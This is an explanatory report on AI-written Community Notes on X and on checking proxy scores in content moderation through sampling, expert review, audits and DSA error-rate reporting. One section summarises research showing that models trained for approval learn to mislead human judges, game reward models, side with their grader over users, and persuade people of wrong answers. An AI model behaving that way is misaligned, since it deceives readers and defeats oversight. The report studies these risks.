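Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. R Street found this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. For example, one AI note correctly explained where a cartoon character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

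Journalists have also found factual errors in AI notes. The Columbia Journalism Review found one that placed a September 2025 event after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, but volunteers kept it off the post. Even the most prolific contributor to Community Notes in autumn 2025 made a serious mistake. This AI account, Zesty Walnut Grackle, had 1,143 notes published in about eleven weeks (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*), and it wrote the false note about the "No Kings" protest video.

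Raters can also hold back accurate AI notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an AI note writer that combines several models and submits only notes that DiResta has approved. DiResta concluded that an accurate, neutrally worded correction may still not win raters' approval. AI-written corrections of the Los Angeles vote-counting rumour had failed along with the human ones. If developers train AI writers on such ratings, the writers may learn to avoid contested subjects altogether.

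DiResta's bot also had trouble getting facts from official sources, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. It often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what an election official had already said. R Street likewise found that AI notes relied heavily on news agencies and professional fact-checkers.

### What training for approval has done elsewhere

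Earlier experiments show how optimising for approval can go wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large AI model in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller models to predict its scores, then used the predicted scores to select answers or to train a model to write them. At first, both the predicted scores and the large model's actual scores rose. With more optimisation, the predicted scores kept rising while the actual scores began to fall.

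For a system that writes several answers and keeps the one with the best predicted score, the researchers found this relationship:

real improvement = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the system would normally write, and a and b depend on the quality of the predictions. The improvement is greatest when d is a ÷ 2b and falls to zero when d is a ÷ b. Keeping the best of three answers gives a d of about 0.66, and the best of a thousand about 2.4. The Community Writer chooses among three drafts, so its selection is quite mild. Training can move a model much further, and X has not published how far training moved CN Grok.

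Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the same danger with human judges. They trained models to win approval, without asking them to deceive anyone, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 points for programming tasks.

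*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), which Li and colleagues cite, found that a model was better than paid people at persuading quiz takers to choose an answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often, which suggests that they had learned during training to please whoever was scoring them.

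Several of the same conditions exist in Community Notes. Volunteers are busy, many probably don't open the sources, and X rewards developers whose notes win approval. An AI writer trained on ratings could therefore learn to satisfy raters in ways that make the notes worse for the much larger number of people who read them.

Notes also have protections that the answers in the 2024 experiment lacked. The people in that experiment judged answers on their own, while a note needs support from both sides. Anyone can follow a note's links, and volunteers can submit a competing note. As with human-written notes, these protections are weakest on subjects where both sides would like the same false note.

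None of these experiments used Community Notes, so they show that the risk is real but not that it has happened there. To find out, X would have to compare the accuracy of CN Grok's notes before and after its training. X's published results compare only how favourably raters judged the notes.

### Notes that volunteers and AI write together

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which give volunteers a larger part in the writing. When an experienced writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words, and Grok decides which suggestions to use in the next version. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions from the first three months.

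Grok adopted criticism of sources most often, 37.7% of the time, and used only 1.2% of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal opinion. Later versions of a note had higher helpfulness scores on average, especially after many revisions, though scores often fell from one version to the next.

In 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion, scores rose more when somebody had challenged the main claim, but also when somebody had only corrected the formatting. Suggestions that included a link or could otherwise be verified did not clearly raise scores more than other suggestions. The sample is small, but the result fits the concern that presentation as well as evidence can raise a score.

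Collaborative notes have rarely reached readers. X published 1.8% of them, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same months. At most about 3% of the 10,600 posts got a published collaborative note, even if every published version was on a different post. A shortage of ratings seems to be a major cause. X treats each revision as a new note, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The median collaborative note had five raters.

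The low rate may also reflect harder posts, since nobody had proposed any other note on 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version of a note to the next, adjusted using the ratings of people who rated both. That would save volunteers' time, though a revision can introduce a mistake that the earlier raters never saw.

### Who runs the writers

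When AI notes first became common, outsiders did not know who was behind most of them. R Street wrote that the operators were unknown, but also that small-scale developers ran the most productive accounts. X's team has since disclosed that its Community Writer operates several accounts and wrote 52% of all notes published in June 2026. In October DiResta reported that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

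X therefore sets the rules for publication and also runs the largest competitor. Its team says the Community Writer has the same access and limits as everyone else. X has also released the code so that others can inspect it. But X forbids developers to train foundation models on its posts, so outsiders may not be able to build their own equivalent of CN Grok. A bias in one widely used model would also affect far more notes than any one volunteer's bias.

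### The case for AI writers

The strongest reason to use AI writers is that most misleading posts get no note at all. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a published note had notes only from AI writers. The Community Writer was also quick, proposing its note first on 60% of the posts where somebody else proposed one too. AI writers therefore no longer seem to have the handicap they had in Li and Bakker's test. The Community Writer also used volunteers' time well, since its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up more than half of the published notes.

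The number of notes X publishes each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, though other changes, such as X's tests of its second scoring model, may have contributed. AI notes may also have replaced some human ones. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of published notes in September 2026, everyone else combined published about 11% fewer than volunteers alone had a year earlier. X's team thinks volunteers often see a good AI note and decide they needn't write another. That would be a sensible use of their time, but some may have lost interest in writing.

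Human raters still decide which notes appear. They rejected some obvious AI errors, and an AI writer whose notes they dislike soon loses most of its daily note allowance. Volunteers can also write about breaking news or local events that an AI system can't research. In June, 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI note of any kind, not even a deleted one.

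## Checking a score against random samples, expert review and surveys

A platform can trust a proxy score only as far as independent checks confirm that it tracks the target. The platform has to repeat those checks because people and software adapt to the score. The doctors' review of X's vaccine notes, for example, came before X had AI writers.

### What each check can detect

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
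|---|---|---|
| Random sample of content | Violations that nobody reported | Very rare harms, and harm concentrated on a few people |
| Expert review of decisions | Wrongful removals and false notes | Posts on which the platform never acted |
| Survey of readers | Notes that people ignore, distrust or misunderstand | Errors that readers don't notice |
| Planted items with known answers | Careless reviewers and broken filters | Kinds of abuse that nobody thought to plant |
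| Appeals | Mistakes that matter to the people affected | Mistakes that nobody appeals, and most missed violations |

A random sample has to include content that the platform never caught. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by Britain's communications regulator, describes two figures that differ in this respect. YouTube estimated that 0.08–0.10% of views in early 2023 went to rule-breaking videos, whether or not it later removed them. X reported that less than 0.1% of views in late 2021 went to rule-breaking posts, but Ofcom lists this among figures that cover only posts the platform later removed. X's figure would therefore fall if X detected fewer of these posts.

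Even a proper random sample gives only an average. Suppose 1,000 people each view 1,000 posts, and 500 of the million views are of posts that break the rules. Half the people might see one bad post each, or five people might see a hundred each, and prevalence is 0.05% either way. Ofcom notes that experts have asked platforms to publish data on how concentrated exposure is.

Planted items are an easy way to measure how much moderators miss, because the platform already knows which items are violations. If it hides 50 known violations in a review queue and moderators catch 40, their recall on those items is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. However, moderators may learn to recognise the planted posts, and the result doesn't cover violations that never reach the queue.

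Appeals are easy to count but hard to interpret. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* suggests looking at both the number of appeals and their success rate when removals suddenly rise, since wrongful removals should lead to more complaints. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the rest, the platform gets 650 appeals. If it decides them all correctly, 200 succeed. The success rate is 31% and the share of removals overturned is 2%, but the true error rate is 10%. A platform could also reduce the number of successful appeals by making the appeal form harder to find.

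### How many items to check

The number of items a platform needs to check depends on how common the thing it is measuring is and how precise the answer must be:

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin of error²

Here p is the expected share, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 out of 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin.

Suppose a platform expects about 90% of its removals to be correct and wants to know the figure to within 3 percentage points. It needs to review about 384 decisions (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03²). That number is nearly the same whether the platform removed a hundred thousand posts or a hundred million. An estimate to within 1 point would require about 3,460 decisions.

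Prevalence takes much more labelling to measure. To estimate a prevalence of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points, the platform needs 1.96² × 0.0005 × 0.9995 ÷ 0.0001², or about 192,000 sampled views. Only about 96 of them would be of rule-breaking content. At 30 seconds per view, labelling the sample would take 1,600 hours.

Measuring a harm that is ten times rarer with the same relative precision requires a sample about ten times larger, or 1.9 million views in this example. Smaller samples can be falsely reassuring. If reviewers find no violations in 10,000 views, the true prevalence could still be as high as 0.03%.

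A platform can save work by sampling risky content more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier marks 1% of views as risky, and 4% of these break the rules, compared with 0.01% of the rest. Overall prevalence is still about 0.05%, but the platform can estimate it to within 0.01 percentage points from about 9,000 risky views and 45,000 others. It is essential to sample the others too, because they include the violations that the classifier missed.

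A larger sample doesn't correct reviewers' mistakes. If the true prevalence is 0.05% and reviewers wrongly mark one in a thousand harmless views as a violation, the measured prevalence is about 0.15%. This is why Meta's figures for violent content could change so much after it gave the people who label its samples new training.

### Small languages

A global average can hide poor moderation in small languages. Suppose 95% of removals are in large languages, where 91% are correct, and 5% are in small languages, where 71% are correct. Overall precision is 90%. A random sample of 384 removals would include about 19 in the small languages, enough to estimate their precision only to within about 20 percentage points.

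The platform therefore needs a separate sample for each language. Measuring precision this way takes a manageable number of reviews. If the platform made only 300 removals in a language, reviewing about 169 of them would give a margin of error of 3 percentage points at an expected precision of 90%. Covering all 24 official languages of the European Union would require reviewing at most about 9,200 decisions.

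Measuring prevalence just as precisely in every language would require sampling 4.6 million views, and the platform may employ only a few people who can read some of those languages. It could accept a wider margin of error or combine several years of data. Planted items and interviews with local users can also reveal serious failures, but they don't give a reliable rate.

### X's three measures for Community Notes

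Besides scoring individual notes, X has judged Community Notes as a whole in three ways. Professional reviewers assessed whether notes were accurate. To test whether notes were informative, X ran a survey experiment in which some people saw a potentially misleading post with a note and others saw it without one. X then compared how many people in each group agreed with the post. It also surveyed users on whether they found the notes helpful.

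The three measures work best together. A persuasive but false note could do well in both surveys, but a competent reviewer should catch it. The experiment would show when an accurate note is so badly written that it changes nobody's mind. None of these methods can measure recall, because they all start from existing notes.

The experiment doesn't need to be large. If 50% of people agree with a post when they see it alone and 35% agree when they see it with a note, agreement falls by 15 points, or 30% in relative terms. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error is about 6 points.

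The public results come from the pilot, which ended more than four years ago. Most people surveyed found the notes helpful, and people who saw a note were 20% to 40% less likely to agree with the post. Professional reviewers rated "most" notes highly for accuracy, which could mean 60% or 99%. The best-known later check, the doctors' review, covered only vaccine notes.

X could update the accuracy figure fairly cheaply. Experts could review 384 randomly chosen AI notes and 384 human ones without knowing who wrote them. If about 90% of each group were accurate, a gap of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. At an hour per note, the work would take 768 hours. Outsiders could do the same review with X's public data, but they would have to pay the experts.

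### What Meta reported about its notes

On 9 September 2026, Meta announced that it was starting to test Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. As evidence of progress in the United States, it reported more than 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes, and more than 200 million people who had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026) argues in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that these figures are little help in judging whether Community Notes is effective.

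| What Meta reported | What would show effectiveness |
|---|---|
| 1.4 million contributors | How many rate notes regularly, and how varied their views and languages are |
| 50,000 notes | The share that experts find accurate and necessary, and the share of misleading posts that get one |
| 200 million people who saw a note in one month | How many people saw the same posts before the notes appeared, and whether the notes changed what readers believed |

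The number of contributors doesn't show how many are active. According to ISD, a Meta executive had said a year earlier that more than 70,000 contributors were active. If the new figure includes everyone who has ever joined, comparing the two can't measure growth. The 200 million figure counts people and doesn't measure whether their beliefs were corrected. Some of them may have seen only the label under a post without opening the full note.

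Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million items in the European Union that carried a fact-checking label in 2025. The comparison is unfair to the notes programme because Meta's software copies a fact-checking label onto matching posts, so one fact-check can account for thousands of labelled items. Mündges writes that every copy of a post needs its own note, whereas Meta says it adds a note to nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree. A better comparison would measure what share of all views of misleading posts went to posts that carried a label or a note.

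Meta says it will launch fully in the 16 countries when it is "confident the product is working well and can be successful". It will then begin to move away from professional fact-checking there. Mündges points out that Meta has not said how fast notes must appear, how many viral falsehoods they must cover, or what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

The design of the test also limits what Meta can learn. According to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, users won't see notes during the test, and fact-checking will continue. Meta can find out whether volunteers reach agreement, and could have experts check the notes they agree on. But it can't observe whether notes reduce sharing, or how raters behave once a note is public. Volunteers can also cite fact-checks during the test, so good results wouldn't show that notes would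 be as good without fact-checkers.

### The Oversight Board's advice

The Oversight Board advised Meta in March 2026 to expand notes only after testing how they work in each setting, including how well they resist organised manipulation and represent different languages. It asked Meta to report every six months on the criteria it was using and how it had applied them to each country. It also repeated earlier advice to keep comparing notes with fact-checks on speed, accuracy and volume when false information threatens public safety.

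In June Meta said it would implement the recommendation on reporting "in part". It promised to keep the Board informed about the programme and any criteria it considered, which it said might include a risk matrix. On 10 September 2026 the Oversight Board said it had not yet received the first report. The Board asked Meta to assess the American programme and release data on it before expanding, and urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

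Meta told the Oversight Board that the two programmes are "fundamentally different". For example, fact-checkers' verdicts can reduce a post's reach, while notes carry no penalty. Yet The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta hopes notes will become its standard way of adding context and end the need for fact-checking. (The article comes from AFP, which takes part in Meta's fact-checking programme.) If the programmes have different purposes, the success of notes can't show that Meta no longer needs fact-checkers. Meta could still prefer milder measures, but that would be a choice about its goals, and performance figures can't settle it.

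The Oversight Board made a broader complaint in October, after Meta had wrongly removed an account of the American "No Kings" protest movement and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president. The Board said that Meta often cites activity, such as the number of accounts removed, but has no public measures of how effective its election enforcement is. Meta does publish prevalence for many kinds of violation, but prevalence measures how often people see rule-breaking content, so it can't show how often Meta acts against harmless posts and accounts.

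### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. A 2024 regulation specifies that the indicators are accuracy, precision and recall, and that companies must describe how they calculated them. Companies also use the same standard template to report how many complaints they received and whether they upheld or reversed the original decisions, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

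The first results are hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that YouTube reported near-zero recall for moderating users' content but near-perfect recall for advertisements. Facebook's recall was also fairly low, and Instagram's was less so.

Such extreme differences may come partly from how companies count missed violations. Suppose software correctly removes 900 posts, human moderators find another 100 that it missed, and a random sample suggests that 9,000 more remain undetected. Recall is 90% if the company counts only the violations it knows about, but 9% if it includes the estimate from the sample, so a company that looks harder for its mistakes reports a worse figure. The regulation calls for recall "for automatically removed content", but nobody can calculate recall from removed posts alone. *Accounting for Trust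 and Safety* argues that measuring quality requires a target that the company sets independently of its operational counts.

Researchers can at least check whether a company's reports agree with one another. Platforms must also send the European Commission a statement of reasons for individual moderation decisions, for a public database. *Trading nuance for scale?* cites studies that found X claimed in these statements to moderate only by hand, while its transparency reports acknowledged automated tools. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but labelled none of their individual decisions as fully automated. The Commission has since matched the database's categories to those in the reports, which makes such comparisons easier.

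*From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram, treats inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance. But a company can make the same mistake in both places, so consistent reports can still be wrong. The Act therefore also requires independent audits of the largest platforms. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the Act's most significant innovations, because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms disclose.

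### Separating the score that rewards from the score that monitors

If a platform uses the same score to reward contributors and to judge the whole system, successful gaming will look like progress. X could instead keep setting AI writers' daily limits from their ratings, but judge the programme by expert reviews that don't affect any writer's limit. If accuracy fell from 97% to 90% between two samples of 384 notes, X would almost certainly notice, even if publication rates were rising, but it could easily miss a fall from 97% to 95% because of sampling error.

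A completely separate review gives writers no reason to care about it, because it never affects them. Spot checks, in which raters earn a reward for matching an expert, give people a reason to be accurate. A platform can use both by drawing two random samples, one for rewards and one only for monitoring. It should also keep the monitoring sample out of its training data, since a model trained on those verdicts could learn the reviewers' habits.

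Using a monitoring score to choose between designs can make it less reliable, even if nobody games it. The winning design's result may be partly luck, as with Twitter's first bridging algorithm, so the platform should test that design again on a fresh sample.

Using several measures makes it harder to hide a failure. A company can raise precision by removing less, but then its recall should fall. It can reduce prevalence by concentrating on popular posts. In an example from Ofcom, one post is probably severe hate speech and gets 100 views an hour, while another may be mildly harmful and gets 10,000. A company judged only by prevalence would review the second post first. A measure of severity would expose this choice, but not if all the measures were combined into one number, because a gain on one could make up for a loss on another.

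Delaying evaluation can make it more accurate. Experts who review a note about an election a month later can use official results that didn't exist when the volunteers rated it. Contributors also gain less from a claim that is convincing for a day and then proves wrong. But a bad AI writer with a limit of 500 notes a day could submit 15,000 before the first monthly review. Delayed reviews are therefore better for judging a system than for stopping harm quickly, which still requires a fast score.

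### Disagreement, gaming and secrecy

Experts often disagree, as the tests of professional fact-checkers showed, so their verdicts are also a proxy. Suppose 90% of notes are accurate, and an expert misjudges one in ten of the accurate notes and one in ten of the inaccurate ones. The expert will approve only 82% of the notes. If three such experts make their mistakes independently, the majority will approve about 88%, much closer to the true 90%.

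Experts who make mistakes can still detect a change in accuracy. If accuracy fell from 97% to 90%, the share of items a single expert approved would fall from about 88% to 82%. Adding reviewers won't correct a prejudice they all share, so the platform should choose people with different backgrounds and publish how often they disagreed. It can also report disputed items separately instead of requiring a verdict on each.

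Companies can game audits too. A company might leave difficult languages out of the sample, define violations narrowly, or moderate more carefully while the auditors are collecting data. Auditors can prevent much of this by drawing the sample directly from the full records at times the company can't predict. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms pay for their own audits, which gives auditors some reason to avoid upsetting a client. Outside researchers with access to the data are a useful second check because they don't depend on the company for payment.

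Keeping some measures secret also makes gaming harder, but people then have to trust the company's account of its own performance. ISD argues that X's openness makes people trust its notes more. A platform can protect an audit by announcing the method and the definition of an error in advance, keeping the choice of items secret until the reviewers have finished, and then publishing the results with as many of the items as privacy allows. Contributors would know that an expert might check any of their notes, but not which ones.
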